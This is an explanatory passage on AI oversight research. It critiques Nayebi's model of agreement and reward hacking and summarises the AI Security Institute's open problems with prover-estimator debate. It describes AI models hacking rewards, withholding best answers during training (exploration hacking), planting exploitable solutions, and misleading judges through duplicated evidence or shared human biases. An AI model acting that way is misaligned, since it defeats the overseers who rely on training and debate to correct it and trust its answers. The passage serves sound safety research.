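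A later version of the paper adds the claim that reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward, is inevitable when there are many states and a limited number of samples. Nayebi reasons that the samples will miss rare states where a lot can go wrong, and recommends concentrating supervision on the situations that matter most for safety. Random samples do tend to miss very rare states, but whether an agent behaves badly in those states depends on how it generalises from the ones it has seen. The recommendation is sensible even if reward hacking is not inevitable.

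Nayebi's model is harsher than reality in some respects, although he presents it as a best case, where anything inefficient would be worse in practice. It treats the states as an unstructured list, whereas a short rule such as "never drive on the pavement" covers any number of them at once. He accepts that agreement is more feasible when the parties can avoid the explosion in the number of states. The model also leaves out training. A language model trained on a large share of human writing may start with beliefs much closer to people's than an arbitrary agent would. The term with D is part of an upper bound, so it doesn't show that agents need that many messages.

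Agreement is too weak a goal in other respects. The agents in the model cooperate, so the model does not cover a machine that sends false messages to win people's trust. Two agents can also agree on a wrong estimate, or agree about the score and then act differently. Setting δ = 0.1 allows them to disagree in a tenth of cases, which may include the most dangerous ones. Reducing δ to one in a million would multiply the second term by ten billion.

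### What remains unsolved

The AI Security Institute considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way. Several of the problems it lists concern prover-estimator debate. Bob, the estimator, needs more computation than Alice, the prover, and nobody knows how far that gap could be reduced. An honest Alice must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. The original form of debate let each side answer the other's arguments, and the Institute would like to restore that ability without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

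Stability is also hard to achieve in practice. The Institute expects most real arguments to contain at least one fragile point. For example, someone who misunderstands the question may collect a hundred pieces of good evidence for the answer to a different question. Accidental mistakes of this kind may do less damage than ones a debater plans, but nobody has proved this.

Pieces of evidence may also be less independent than they appear. If 200 studies each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it is practically impossible for 50 of them to be wrong. But if all 200 rely on the same data, which have a 5% chance of being faulty, there is a 5% chance that all of them are wrong. An AI could make a judge overconfident by presenting one source in many forms.

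Training itself creates some problems. A model might deliberately withhold its best answers so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. If a task has many acceptable solutions, a model might choose one that leaves an opening for later misuse, and a judge who checks only whether the solution works would accept it. For questions with no fully correct answer, current theorems allow a debate to end with any answer. The Institute is looking for a definition of honesty that would at least make the model give its best guess.

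Systematic human error may be the most serious problem, because the protocols take human judgment as the standard of truth. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority of 11 judges is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If a shared bias makes them all wrong about the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, however many judges there are. A dishonest debater who knows about the bias can steer the debate towards those questions, and the judges may then be wrong far more often. The Institute asks whether a protocol could let the estimator block such questions before they reach the judge, but nobody has yet shown how.
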